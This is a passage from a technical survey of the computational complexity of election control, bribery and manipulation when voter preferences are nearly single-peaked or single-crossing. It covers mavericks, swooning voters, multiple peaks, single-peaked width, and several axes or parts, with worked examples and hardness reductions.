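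For both targets on a line, the complexity depends on how the input describes the voters. The midpoints between m parties divide the line into at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 stretches, and all voters in the same stretch have the same ranking, so they belong to the same type. The input can list every voter separately or give only the number of voters of each type. With ten parties, the second description needs at most 46 numbers, however many voters there are.

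Suppose the favoured party p has 16 voters, and four other groups of 4, 7, 9 and 15 voters are far apart from one another along the line. Each group has an opposition party already running nearby and an unregistered coalition party even closer. The group votes for the coalition party if it runs and for the opposition party otherwise. The chair may add two parties and wants the coalition to get at least 32 of the 51 votes, with at least half of the coalition's votes going to p.

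| Places where the chair adds a party | Coalition's votes | p's share of them |
|---|---|---|
| those with 4 and 7 voters | 27 | 59% |
| those with 7 and 9 voters | 32 | 50% |
| those with 4 and 15 voters | 35 | 46% |

The added parties must have at least 16 votes in total for the coalition to reach its target, and at most 16 for p to keep its half. So the chair must find numbers in the list that add up to exactly 16. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard if the numbers may be very large.

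An algorithm can solve it by going through the four places and recording which totals the added parties can reach with zero, one or two additions. The totals range from 0 to 35, so the table has 108 entries. If the numbers of voters were about a billion times as large, the input by type would still consist of a few numbers of about ten digits each, but the table would have roughly 10¹¹ entries. The algorithm would be extremely slow for an input this short. If the input listed every voter separately, it would have about 50 billion entries, and the running time would be in proportion to its length. The algorithm therefore takes polynomial time when the input lists every voter, but not when it groups voters by type.

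In general, adding a party may also take votes from p, so the table must record the coalition's total and p's total together, and its size grows with the square of the number of voters. Barr and colleagues prove that each of the four actions, with either target, is NP-hard when the input lists types and in P when it lists voters.

This hardness would protect few real elections, because it requires both many parties and enormous numbers of voters. If the chair can choose from 20 parties to add, there are only about a million sets to try, however many people vote.

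The problem is also easy for both kinds of input if the coalition's parties are all neighbours on the line. When adding coalition parties, for example, the chair need only try single parties and pairs, because a party added between two others gains the coalition nothing and may take votes from p. The subset-sum problem arises only when opposition parties divide the coalition into many stretches, each contributing its own number of votes.

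## What happens when a few voters do not fit the pattern?

The algorithms for single-peaked and single-crossing elections assume that every voter fits the pattern, but one voter can be enough to break it. Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler (2012), in *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, give an example in which many voters rank abcd and many others rank dcba. These rankings are single-peaked only on the axis a, b, c, d or its reverse. One extra voter with the ranking abdc breaks the pattern, because c lies between b and d on the axis and this voter ranks it below both.

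The election is still single-crossing, with the new voter between the two camps. Adding another voter with the ranking bacd breaks single-crossing too. Both new voters would have to go between the camps, but one has switched only c and d and the other only a and b, so in either order one of these pairs would switch more than once.

### How often real preferences fit

Few elections in the available data fit either pattern exactly. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, drew 6,000 elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters from twelve datasets of sports results, music charts and rankings of cities, countries and universities. Only 1.3% were single-peaked and 2.3% single-crossing. Nearly all of these came from one dataset of weekly rankings of fighters, where each "voter" is one week's ranking.

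Most of the other elections were not close to either pattern. Making half of the elections single-peaked would require deleting up to 23 of the 30 voters in each, and making half single-crossing would require deleting up to 20. Deleting candidates worked little better. Only about 15% of the elections fit either pattern after four of the 15 candidates were deleted, and about 56% after ten were. However, 86% of the elections had a Condorcet winner, a consequence of the patterns that often held even in elections that did not fit them.

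These "voters" are races, weeks and statistical indicators, so the figures may not reflect how people vote in political elections. There is less evidence on people's votes, but it points the same way. Boehmer and Schaar report that Sui and colleagues studied two elections from the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 votes, and found that over 95% of the voters would have to be removed to make either one single-peaked. The same Irish data come much closer to a two-dimensional version of single-peakedness, as Elkind and colleagues also note. Mattei found that 0.03% of three- and four-candidate elections built from Netflix film ratings were single-peaked. Even expert judges who broadly agree do not fit the pattern exactly. *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph* (2020) found no single-peaked axis for any of 20 sets of figure-skating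 rankings from 1998.

Faliszewski and colleagues cite studies of US elections with few candidates in which most voters fit the left-right order. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the six rankings of three candidates fit any given axis, so about two-thirds of voters would fit even if they ranked the candidates at random. Better tests need more candidates, but Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Drawing a Map of Elections* that many real data sources have only three or four.

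The newest comparison measures the number of swaps of adjacent candidates needed to make all the votes fit. Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Group-Separable Elections*, simulated elections with eight candidates and 96 voters. When voters and candidates were random points in a square, as if politics had two issues, the nearest single-peaked election was on average 2.8 swaps per voter away. For completely random rankings it was 7.0. (Two rankings of eight candidates can differ by at most 28 swaps.)

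They also analysed 3,102 real elections, though 2,710 came from a single source. They mainly asked which of several patterns each election was nearest to, though an election could still be far from its nearest pattern. Music charts were mostly nearest to single-peaked elections, while sports results were mostly nearest to group-separable ones. In a group-separable election, any set of candidates can be split into two parts such that each voter prefers everyone in one part to everyone in the other.

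### How many mavericks control can tolerate

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra studied this problem in their 2011 work on nearly single-peaked electorates, published in a journal in 2014. They call a voter a maverick if the voter's preferences do not fit the axis that the other voters share. A maverick might judge candidates by religion or hairstyle instead of politics. As before, the chair knows the axis, so can identify the mavericks by checking each vote against it.

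The number of mavericks that leaves a problem easy depends on the problem:

| Problem | Type | Voters weighted? | Effect of mavericks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or deleting voters, approval or Condorcet | control | no | easy with logarithmically many |
| Adding or deleting candidates, plurality | control | no | easy with any fixed number |
| Changing voters' ballots, approval | bribery | no | easy with logarithmically many |
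| Coalition voting, three candidates, Borda or veto | manipulation | yes | NP-complete with one |

For adding voters under approval voting, only unregistered mavericks are a problem, because the greedy algorithm needs only the unregistered ballots to fit the axis. Faliszewski and colleagues' algorithm tries every set of unregistered mavericks to add. For each set, it registers those mavericks, discards the others, reduces the budget by the number added, and runs the greedy algorithm on the remaining unregistered voters, who all fit the axis.

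Suppose the axis is a, p, b, c and the registered voters approve {a}, {a}, {a, p}, {p, b}, {b, c} and {b, c}. The scores are 3 for a, 2 for p, 3 for b and 2 for c. Four of the unregistered voters fit the axis: two approve {a, p} and two approve {p, b, c}. The other two are mavericks. One approves {p, c} and the other approves {a, p, c}, so both skip b. The chair may add three voters and wants p to be the sole winner.

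| Mavericks added | Budget left | Other voters needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 4 | fails |
| {p, c} | 2 | 2 | succeeds |
| {a, p, c} | 2 | 3 | fails |
| both | 1 | 2 | fails |

In the second row, the chair also adds one {a, p} voter and one {p, b, c} voter, and p wins with 5 votes to 4 for each rival.

With M unregistered mavericks, there are 2^M sets to try. If M is at most c log₂ I, where c is a constant and I is the size of the input, there are at most I^c sets, so the whole method takes polynomial time. For example, with an input of a million symbols and 20 mavericks, the greedy algorithm runs about a million times. If M grows like the square of log I, the number of runs grows faster than any polynomial in I, but much more slowly than an exponential function of I.

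The only change for deleting voters is that the algorithm marks the mavericks the chair keeps as undeletable, since they still vote. The greedy method still works because it only requires the deletable ballots to fit the axis.

Under the Condorcet rule, the algorithm must do more than try every set of mavericks, because ordinary voters on the same side of p are no longer interchangeable. If some mavericks rank a distant candidate above p but p's neighbour below p, the distant candidate may be the more dangerous rival. Each ordinary voter whose favourite is to the left of p ranks some number of the nearest left-hand candidates above p. The chair should add the voters for whom this number is smallest, or delete those for whom it is largest. For each set of mavericks, the algorithm therefore tries every combination of how many voters to choose from the left and how many from the right.

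This would rarely help much on the elections that Boehmer and Schaar collected. When 23 of 30 voters are mavericks, the algorithm may have to try about eight million sets.

Candidate control under plurality can be solved efficiently only with fewer mavericks than voter control, because each maverick may end up voting for any of the m candidates, whereas voter control needs only a yes-or-no decision for each maverick. For adding candidates, the algorithm tries every combination of guesses about whom the mavericks will vote for. For each combination, it adds the guessed candidates and discards every unregistered candidate whom a maverick prefers to the guess. If a maverick prefers a candidate who is already standing, the guess fails. Otherwise the mavericks' votes are fixed, so the algorithm can replace each maverick with a single-peaked voter who has the same favourite, then run the usual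 algorithm for single-peaked voters. With 50 candidates, two mavericks require 2,500 combinations, but ten require about 10¹⁷.

### When one maverick is enough

A single maverick does not make any of these control problems hard. The hardness result for one maverick concerns manipulation by a coalition whose members have different weights, such as shareholders with different numbers of shares.

Under the veto rule with three candidates on the axis a, p, b, candidate p always wins or ties if all votes are single-peaked, because nobody ranks p last. Suppose instead that one maverick of weight 11 ranks a > b > p, and a coalition of four voters with weights 3, 5, 6 and 8 wants p to win. Candidate p has 22 points if no coalition member vetoes it. Before the coalition's vetoes, a and b would each have 33 points, so the coalition must veto each of them with a weight of at least 11. It can do this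 only by splitting into two groups of equal weight, 3 and 8 against 5 and 6. If the weights were 3, 5, 6 and 10 and the maverick had weight 12, no equal split would exist and p could not win.

As in the earlier 3-veto example, finding an equal split is NP-hard. Faliszewski and colleagues use the same idea for Borda and for every other three-candidate scoring rule that distinguishes second place from last. The hardness depends on the number of candidates, however. With four candidates, two are in the middle of the axis, and one maverick can veto only one of them. The other gets every point, so p can win only if nobody outside the coalition vetoes it, which is easy to check. With k mavericks, the problem under veto is NP-complete for three to k + 2 candidates and easy for more.

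One maverick can also undermine a rule that is safe from strategic voting when everyone is single-peaked, such as electing the middle voter's favourite. Suppose that, on the axis L, M, R, three voters like L best, one likes M best and two like R best. A seventh voter, the maverick, ranks R > L > M. The middle voter's favourite is M, so M wins. If the maverick pretends to like L best, L wins instead, and the maverick prefers L to M. A voter who likes R best and fits the axis could never gain this way, because such a voter prefers M to L.

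### Voters who swoon

Mavericks are a few voters who may deviate in any way. Faliszewski and colleagues also studied electorates in which every voter may deviate slightly. In a swoon election, each voter may put any one candidate first for personal reasons, as long as the rest of the ranking is single-peaked on the axis.

Swooning voters make both adding and deleting candidates under plurality NP-complete again. A swooning voter can rank any candidate first and any other candidate second, because the second-placed candidate can be the voter's peak on the axis. Plurality counts only first places, so when a voter switches to a new candidate, only the voter's top two places matter. The axis therefore no longer limits which rivals the new candidate can take votes from.

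The proof for adding candidates starts from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, with 3κ items and n sets. The registered candidates are p, a rival d and one candidate for each item, and there is one unregistered candidate for each set. The chair may add κ candidates, and a tie for first place counts as winning. The voters are:

- for each set and each item in it, 2κ voters who rank the set's candidate first and the item second
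- for each set, one voter who ranks the set's candidate first and p second
- further voters for p, d and the items, so that without any newcomers p has 2nκ + κ votes, d has 2nκ and each item has 2nκ + 2κ

Each newcomer takes one vote from p and 2κ votes from each of three items. An item stays ahead of p unless some newcomer covers it. So the chair needs newcomers that together cover every item, and κ sets can cover 3κ items only if they do not overlap. The rival d prevents the chair from using more than κ newcomers, even if the budget allows more.

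For example, let the sets be A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {3, 4, 5}, C = {4, 5, 6} and D = {1, 3, 5}, so κ = 2 and n = 4.

| Newcomers | p | d | Items in no added set | Items in one added set | Items in both added sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18 | 16 | 20 | – | – |
| A and B | 16 | 16 | 20 (item 6) | 16 | 12 (item 3) |
| A and C | 16 | 16 | – | 16 | – |

Each newcomer gets 13 votes and takes votes from p and from three items anywhere on the axis, not just from its two neighbours. A and C are the only pair of newcomers with which p ties for first place.

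A small extension of the proof covers elections in which mavericks are a small share of the voters. Faliszewski and colleagues add blocks of single-peaked voters to the swoon election, with each block giving every registered candidate one first place. The blocks leave the gaps between these candidates unchanged, and the chair's problem stays the same. Adding enough blocks makes the number of mavericks smaller than any fixed root of the input size. Plurality candidate control is therefore NP-complete even if mavericks make up a vanishing share of the electorate, as long as their number can keep growing.

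Plurality candidate control stays easy even if every voter deviates, as long as each ranking is at most k swaps of adjacent candidates away from a single-peaked one, for a fixed k. A candidate's score then depends on the k + 1 nearest candidates on each side instead of just the nearest. For example, on the axis a, b, c, d, e, a voter who ranks ecdba is one swap away from the single-peaked edcba. This voter prefers c to both of its neighbours, b and d, but votes for e, which is two places from c. A swoon can take far more swaps, because the favourite may have to move up from the bottom of the ranking. If the number of swaps allowed per voter grows to m − 2, the problem is NP-complete again.

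### Measuring the distance to each pattern

An algorithm that tolerates a few mavericks is useful only if we have an axis on which there are few of them. Erdélyi and colleagues show that when the axis is known, measuring the distance to single-peakedness is always easy. To count the voters who must be deleted, one checks whether each vote is single-peaked on the axis. To count swaps, one can build the nearest single-peaked ranking for each vote from last place upwards. At each step, one of the two end candidates on the remaining axis must go last, which takes one swap for every remaining candidate whom the voter ranks lower. The remaining candidates are always consecutive on the axis, so with m candidates there are fewer than m² sets to consider.

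The problem is harder if the axis is unknown. In an example from Erdélyi and colleagues, 100 voters rank abcde, 100 rank edcba, one ranks abced and one ranks edcab. To make this election single-peaked, one can delete the last two voters, delete two candidates (a and e) or make two swaps (d with e in one vote and a with b in the other). The election is already single-crossing, so its distance from that pattern is zero. Here the answers are easy to see, but in general the complexity depends on both the pattern and the type of change:

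| Smallest number of | To become single-peaked | To become single-crossing |
|---|---|---|
| deleted voters | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| deleted candidates | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| swaps in total | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The two deletion problems swap places because the patterns order different things. For single-crossing elections, one can try each voter u as the first in the order and list, for every other voter, the pairs of candidates on which that voter disagrees with u. The voters who stay fit the pattern exactly when these lists are nested, each containing the one before. Finding the longest such chain of voters is easy. Bredereck and colleagues proved both single-crossing entries for deletion in *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?*

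A similar step-by-step method works for deleting candidates to make an election single-peaked. A vote is single-peaked on an axis if it has no valley, meaning no candidate ranked below both of its immediate neighbours. The algorithm can therefore go through the candidates from some fixed voter's last choice to their first, and either delete each one or place it next to the innermost candidate on the left or right. To check for valleys, it needs to store only the two innermost candidates on each side. This method does not work for deleting voters, because a valley then requires deleting that voter instead of ruling out the placement, and the same voter may have another valley later. The algorithm would have to keep track of which voters it has already deleted, and there may be exponentially many possibilities.

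*Nearly Group-Separable Elections* gives algorithms for swaps that are fast when d, the total number of swaps over all voters, is small. An election that is not single-peaked contains one of two forbidden patterns, each made up of six comparisons between candidates. At least one of the six must change, so the algorithm tries changing each in turn and repeats, which takes about 6^d times a polynomial number of steps. The corresponding bound for single-crossing elections is 9^d. But d can be large even when voters agree on almost everything. In simulated elections of this kind, 96 voters needed about 31 swaps on average to become single-peaked, and 6³¹ is more than 10²⁴. With eight candidates, trying all 20,160 axes is much quicker.

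Finding an axis with few mavericks is easier. Each forbidden pattern for single-peaked rankings involves at most three voters, at least one of whom must be a maverick. An algorithm can try removing each of these voters separately, then repeat the process on the voters who remain. This finds an axis with at most k mavericks, if one exists, after about 3^k attempts, or 59,049 for k = 10. It takes polynomial time if the number of mavericks is logarithmic in the input size. So for full rankings, a chair who does not know the axis can find a suitable one whenever there are few enough mavericks for the Condorcet algorithm to handle.

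## How far can preferences depart from single-peaked before voter control becomes hard?

Counting mavericks works well when most voters follow the axis exactly. If every voter strays from it a little, everyone is a maverick, and algorithms that tolerate a few mavericks don't help. Researchers have therefore studied four other measures of how far an election is from single-peaked. Each is a number k that equals 1 for single-peaked elections and grows with the distance from them. Under several rules, control by adding or deleting voters becomes NP-hard once k reaches 2 or 3.

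### Four measures

An election is k-peaked on an axis if, for each voter separately, we can cut the axis into at most k stretches on each of which that voter's ranking is single-peaked. Yang and Guo give the example of a group choosing a date. A voter who ranks Monday > Friday > Tuesday > Thursday > Wednesday has two peaks on the axis of weekdays. If we cut the axis between Wednesday and Thursday, the ranking falls from Monday to Wednesday on one side and rises from Thursday to Friday on the other.

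An election has single-peaked width k if we can sort the candidates into groups of at most k such that every voter ranks the members of each group next to one another, and the election is single-peaked once each group counts as one candidate. Suppose a left-wing party has two candidates L₁ and L₂, a right-wing party has R₁ and R₂, and C stands in the centre. Three voters rank

- L₁ > L₂ > C > R₁ > R₂
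- L₂ > L₁ > C > R₂ > R₁
- R₁ > R₂ > C > L₁ > L₂

These votes are not single-peaked, because three different candidates come last. The rankings of the parties are single-peaked on the axis L, C, R, so the width is 2.

An election fits k axes if each vote is single-peaked on at least one of them. Erdélyi and colleagues suggest this measure for elections with several issues, where each voter ranks the candidates by the issue they care about most. For example, the votes abcd and dcba fit the axis a, b, c, d, and the votes cadb and bdac fit the axis c, a, d, b. No single axis fits all four votes.

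Finally, we can partition the candidates into k parts so that the election is single-peaked within each part. Suppose a town votes on three sizes of park and three sizes of library. Each voter has a favourite size of each and likes the other sizes less the further they are from it, but may interleave parks and libraries in any way in their ranking. This election needs at most two parts, the parks and the libraries.

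An election of width k can be split into at most k single-peaked parts, and an election with k such parts has an axis on which every voter has at most k peaks. To split an election of width k, we can put one member of every group into the first part, another member of every group into the second, and so on. Voters rank the candidates within a part in the same order as the groups they come from, so each part is single-peaked. Laying the axes of the k parts end to end then gives an axis on which every voter has at most k peaks. A hardness proof for width 2 therefore also applies to two parts and two peaks, and an algorithm for two peaks also works for two parts and width 2.

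Yang notes that in general the number of axes neither bounds nor follows from the width or the number of parts. In the example with the votes abcd, dcba, cadb and bdac, two axes are enough, but the width is 4 because no group of two or three candidates stays together on every ballot. An election with M mavericks needs at most M + 1 axes, since each maverick can have their own axis, but an election with two axes can have thousands of mavericks.

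Every election meets each condition for a large enough k. Preferences over any two candidates are single-peaked, so an election with ten candidates never needs more than five parts or five peaks. The interesting cases are k = 2 and k = 3.

Voter control under Borda is NP-hard even when preferences are single-peaked (k = 1). Candidate control under plurality is NP-complete with two peaks, because it is NP-complete for swooning voters. These voters may rank any one candidate first but are otherwise single-peaked, so their preferences have at most two peaks.

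### r-approval without any pattern

Even when voters may hold any preferences, voter control under r-approval is hard only if r is large enough. *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections* (Lin, 2010) shows exactly how large r must be, for both r-approval and r-veto. Under r-veto, each voter gives a point to everyone except their bottom r candidates.

| Rule | Adding voters | Deleting voters |
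|---|---|---|
| r-approval | easy for r ≤ 3, NP-complete for r ≥ 4 | easy for r ≤ 2, NP-complete for r ≥ 3 |
| r-veto | easy for r ≤ 2, NP-complete for r ≥ 3 | easy for r ≤ 3, NP-complete for r ≥ 4 |

The number of rivals that each useful ballot affects explains all four thresholds. Under r-approval, a ballot worth adding approves p and r − 1 rivals, and a ballot worth deleting approves r rivals but not p. Under r-veto, a ballot worth adding vetoes r rivals, and a ballot worth deleting vetoes p and r − 1 rivals.

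If each useful ballot affects at most two rivals, we can treat the rivals as points in a network and the ballots as links between them. The chair's task is then a matching or covering problem, which known algorithms solve quickly. With three rivals per ballot, the ballots can encode Exact Cover by 3-Sets, which is NP-complete.

A variant in *Complexity of Conformant Election Manipulation* (2023) supports this explanation. Under 3-approval, the problem becomes NP-complete when the chair must add exactly k voters instead of at most k. If at least k unregistered voters approve p, this requirement changes nothing, because adding such a voter never hurts p. The hard cases are therefore those in which the chair must also add voters who approve three of p's rivals.

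### Adding voters when ballots have two peaks

Yang and Guo studied how many peaks per voter are enough to bring these hardness results back.

| Peaks per voter | Adding voters, r-approval | Deleting voters, r-approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | easy | easy |
| 2 | easy for every fixed r, NP-complete if r may grow | NP-complete for every fixed r ≥ 3 |
| 3 or more | NP-complete for every fixed r ≥ 4 | NP-complete for every fixed r ≥ 3 |

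For smaller r, the problems are easy without any restriction. All the results hold in both winner models, and the hardness results also apply to approval voting.

The algorithm for adding voters with two peaks works along the axis and considers only ballots that approve p, since the chair needs no others. Each of these ballots approves a near stretch of the axis, which contains p, and possibly a far stretch elsewhere. Ballots with only a near stretch come in at most r kinds, so the algorithm tries every combination of how many of each kind to add.

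It then sorts the remaining ballots by the right-hand end of their far stretch and goes through them in this order. As it does so, it keeps track of

- the number of ballots added so far
- the highest score of any rival so far
- the exact scores of the r − 1 candidates on each side of p
- the exact scores of the r − 1 candidates up to and including the right-hand end of the latest far stretch.

A far stretch contains at most r − 1 candidates, and no later far stretch ends further left. Every candidate further back that isn't close to p therefore already has a final score, and the algorithm no longer needs to store which ballots produced it.

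The method takes polynomial time for each fixed r but is too slow to be practical. For r = 4, the bound on the number of table entries contains the tenth power of the sum of the number of registered voters and the budget. If that sum is 100, its tenth power is 10²⁰.

The method fails with three peaks because a ballot can then have two far stretches. If the algorithm sorts by one, the other may still lie anywhere.

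The method also requires r to be fixed. If r may grow with the number of candidates, two peaks are enough for NP-completeness, because the near stretch can be long enough to encode information too. Yang and Guo start from a scheduling problem in which each of n jobs has up to three possible time slots, and we must choose one slot per job so that no two overlap. Each possible slot becomes an unregistered voter whose far stretch is that slot. The near stretch is a window of n candidates, and its position around p indicates the job. The registered votes allow at most one added ballot per job and at most one added approval of each moment in time.

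### Deleting voters when ballots have two peaks

Take the axis a, b, c, d, e, f, g, p, h, i, j, k, and let six voters approve three candidates each:

| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, g |
| 2 | a, e, f |
| 3 | b, c, f |
| 4 | c, d, g |
| 5 | p, h, i |
| 6 | p, j, k |

Each ballot consists of at most two stretches, so two peaks are enough. Candidates a, b, c, f, g and p have two votes each, and the others have one. The chair wants p to win alone and may delete two voters.

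Voters 5 and 6 should stay, so p keeps its two votes and every rival must end up with at most one. The voters who remain from the first four therefore cannot share a candidate. Voters 2 and 4 are the only pair that share none, so the chair has to delete voters 1 and 3.

To see the general problem, we can draw voters 1 to 4 as points and link any two who approve a common candidate. The chair must delete at least one point from every linked pair. This is the Vertex Cover problem, which is NP-hard even if no point has more than three links.

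It remains to show that two-peaked ballots can represent every such network. A 2-interval representation gives each point of a network two intervals on a line, so that two points are linked exactly when an interval of one meets an interval of the other. Yang and Guo proved that if no point has more than three links, there is a representation in which one of each point's intervals is a single position and intervals meet only at their ends, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find it. Each point then becomes a voter who approves the candidates at its three end positions, two of them neighbours on the axis and one elsewhere. In the example, voter 1 has the interval from a to b and the single position g.

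If each voter could approve only one stretch, the points would be ordinary intervals on a line, and the greedy algorithm for single-peaked ballots would solve the problem.

The same networks can be used to prove that adding voters is hard with three peaks and r = 4. Each unregistered voter approves p and the three candidates of a point. Given the registered votes, p can win only if each rival gains at most one vote, so the chair has to find voters who share no approved candidate except p.

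A ballot worth adding uses one approval and one peak on p, while a ballot worth deleting does not approve p and can use all its approvals and peaks on other candidates. Deletion therefore becomes hard with one fewer peak and at a value of r that is one smaller.

### r-approval with several axes or several parts

The position of p has an even larger effect when voters follow different axes. Under r-approval, a voter who fits one of k axes approves r consecutive candidates on it. A ballot worth adding includes p, so there are at most r such ballots per axis and kr in total. With two axes and r = 4, there are at most eight kinds of ballot. A chair who may add up to 20 voters then has only about three million combinations to try, however many voters and candidates there are.

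Yang proved by integer programming that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable when parameterized by k and r together. The algorithm uses only the ballots that approve p, so it doesn't need to know the axes. This is useful because finding the axes can be difficult. Yang gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two axes are enough for an election, but Erdélyi and colleagues proved that the question is NP-hard for three or more.

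By contrast, deleting voters is NP-hard for every r ≥ 3 with only two axes, and the elections in Yang's proof also need only two parts. Ballots worth deleting can lie anywhere on either axis, so the number of relevant candidates is unbounded.

If we partition the candidates into parts instead, adding voters is easy for two parts, because such elections are two-peaked. It becomes NP-hard for three parts and r ≥ 4. The proof starts from Exact Cover by 3-Sets with 3κ items and 3κ sets. One part of the candidates represents the items, another contains three candidates for each set (one per item in the set), and the third contains p. The unregistered voters all approve p. For each set, they include

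- one voter who approves all three of the set's candidates
- three voters who each approve one of the set's candidates and two candidates who represent the corresponding item.

The chair has to add 5κ voters, and every rival has room for only one more vote. For each set, the chair can therefore use either the single voter or some of the other three, but not both. Using one voter per set gives only 3κ voters, and using all three instead of one adds two more, so the chair must use all three for κ sets. Each item also has room for only one vote, so these κ sets cannot overlap and must cover every item exactly once.

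### Condorcet with bounded width

Yang and Guo proved that, under the Condorcet rule, control by adding voters and control by deleting voters are both fixed-parameter tractable when the width is the parameter, so both stay easy for any fixed width.

Let G be the group that contains p. For rivals outside G, the three-group count from single-peaked elections still works. Let L, P and R be the numbers of voters in the final election whose favourite group lies to the left of G, is G itself, or lies to the right. Then p beats every rival outside G exactly when L < P + R and R < P + L. (The proof as printed demands L = R, which is stricter than necessary. With L = 1, P = 4 and R = 0, for example, p beats everyone outside G.)

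Inside G, preferences may take any form, but there are at most k − 1 rivals. Two voters have the same effect on p's chances if their favourite groups lie on the same side and they rank the same members of G above p. This gives at most 3 · 2^(k−1) types of voter, or six for width 2 and 48 for width 5. The integer programme has one variable for each type, namely the number of voters of that type whom the chair adds or deletes. Its constraints are

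- the budget
- the number of voters available of each type
- the two inequalities for L, P and R
- for each rival q in G, a majority for p over q.

An algorithm due to Hendrik Lenstra solves integer programmes in fixed-parameter time when the parameter is the number of variables.

In the following example, the groups from left to right are {a}, {p, q} and {b}. Of the five registered voters, three rank aqpb, one ranks pqab and one ranks bqpa. Of the five unregistered voters, three rank bpqa and two rank apqb. The chair may add four of them.

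| bpqa added | apqb added | p against a | p against q | p against b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2–3 | 1–4 | 4–1 |
| 3 | 0 | 5–3 | 4–4 | 4–4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4–5 | 5–4 | 6–3 |
| 3 | 1 | 5–4 | 5–4 | 5–4 |

Only the last choice works. The chair has to add a voter who ranks a first, even though a initially beats p, because this voter also prefers p to q. In a single-peaked election, adding a voter from the larger outer group never helps.

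### Copeland and maximin with bounded width

Under the other head-to-head rules, voter control becomes hard with much smaller departures from single-peaked preferences. "Easy" in the table means solvable in polynomial time for each fixed width. The entries cover both adding and deleting voters.

| Rule | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet | easy | easy | easy |
| Llull (Copeland^1) | easy | easy | NP-complete |
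| Maximin | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Copeland^α with α < 1 | open | NP-complete | NP-complete |

For Copeland^α with α below 1, the hardness proof relies on a tie being worth less than a win. Each of the 3κ items becomes a group of two candidates, and another group contains p and a companion p′. The κ registered voters rank the groups in one order, with p's group last, and the unregistered voters rank them in the opposite order. If the chair adds κ voters, every contest between candidates from different groups is a tie.

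All the unregistered voters prefer p to p′, so p has one win and 6κ ties, for a score of 6κα + 1. If the candidates in another pair do not tie, the stronger one has the same score as p. If they tie, both score (6κ + 1)α, which is less. The chair must therefore produce a tie within every other pair for p to win alone. The registered votes are set up so that a pair ties if and only if exactly one added voter represents a set containing that pair's item, so the chair has to find an exact cover.

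This proof fails under Llull's rule, where a tie is worth as much as a win. When groups have at most two members, one member of each pair always beats or ties the other, so a weak Condorcet winner always exists. Llull's rule and maximin then elect exactly the weak Condorcet winners, and a similar integer programme solves the problem.

The candidates in a group of three can form a cycle in which each loses to another. Yang and Guo used such cycles to prove hardness, and Yang later found a simpler construction that covers both rules. Each item becomes a group of three candidates, x, y and z, and p forms a group alone. Of the κ registered voters, two rank xyz within each group and κ − 2 rank yzx. All κ rank p last. Each unregistered voter ranks p first, and ranks a group yzx if the voter's set contains that group's item and zxy if it does not. After κ unregistered voters are added, p ties with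 everyone, and candidates from different groups tie. So p wins alone exactly when every other candidate loses to a member of their own group.

For κ = 4, the contests within a group depend on how many of the four added sets contain the item:

| Added sets containing the item | x against y | y against z | z against x | Who is unbeaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6–2 | 4–4 | 6–2 | z |
| 1 | 5–3 | 5–3 | 6–2 | nobody |
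| 2 | 4–4 | 6–2 | 6–2 | y |
| 3 | 3–5 | 7–1 | 6–2 | y |

Again, only an exact cover makes p the sole winner.

Both constructions leave an even number of voters, which Yang and Guo show is essential for Copeland^α. If the final number of voters is odd, voter control is fixed-parameter tractable in the width for any rule that satisfies two conditions. The winners must not change when candidates outside the Smith set (the smallest set of candidates who all beat everyone outside it) are removed, and the problem must be fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates. The algorithm replaces all the groups to the left of p's group with a single candidate and all the groups to the right with another, which leaves at most k + 2 candidates. Copeland^α, Kemeny and Schulze meet both conditions, but Maximin does not because it may elect a candidate outside the Smith set.

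Destructive control by adding or deleting voters is less sensitive to departures from single-peaked preferences. Under Copeland^α and maximin, it is NP-hard for unrestricted preferences but fixed-parameter tractable in the single-peaked width, whether the number of voters is odd or even.

### Head-to-head rules with several axes or several parts

Yang also settled most cases for several axes and several parts. The table summarises constructive voter control with r fixed. "Easy" means solvable in polynomial time for each fixed number of axes or parts.

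| Rule | Action | 2 or more axes | 2 parts | 3 or more parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-approval | adding | easy | easy | NP-hard for r ≥ 4 |
| r-approval | deleting | NP-hard for r ≥ 3 | NP-hard for r ≥ 3 | NP-hard for r ≥ 3 |
| Condorcet | both | easy | open | NP-hard |
| Llull and maximin | both | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Copeland^α with α < 1 | both | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Borda | both | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

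Voter control under the Condorcet rule stays easy on several axes because the greedy choice used for elections with mavericks still applies. Among voters with the same axis whose favourites lie on the same side of p, the sets of candidates ranked above p are nested, so the chair knows whom to add or delete first. With k axes, the chair only has to choose how many voters to add or delete for each axis and side, which means choosing 2k numbers. Trying all combinations takes polynomial time for fixed k. Yang's integer programme is faster and shows that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k, provided the axes are part of the input.

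With several parts, this nesting disappears because p's position does not constrain the positions of rivals in other parts. The candidates in another part whom a voter ranks above p still form a stretch, but it may lie anywhere. With three parts and p alone in one of them, each voter has two such stretches, which is enough for the same kind of reduction as under r-approval. With two parts, each voter has at most one such stretch, and the complexity is unknown.

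Under Llull's rule, maximin and Copeland^α, the chair cannot treat voters who rank the same candidates above p as interchangeable, because contests between rivals also affect the result. The constructions with pairs and triples of candidates fit two axes, one for the registered voters and one for the unregistered voters. These problems are therefore NP-hard even when voters hold only two views of what the main issue is and each voter's preferences are single-peaked on the corresponding axis.

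### When pairs of candidates may switch twice

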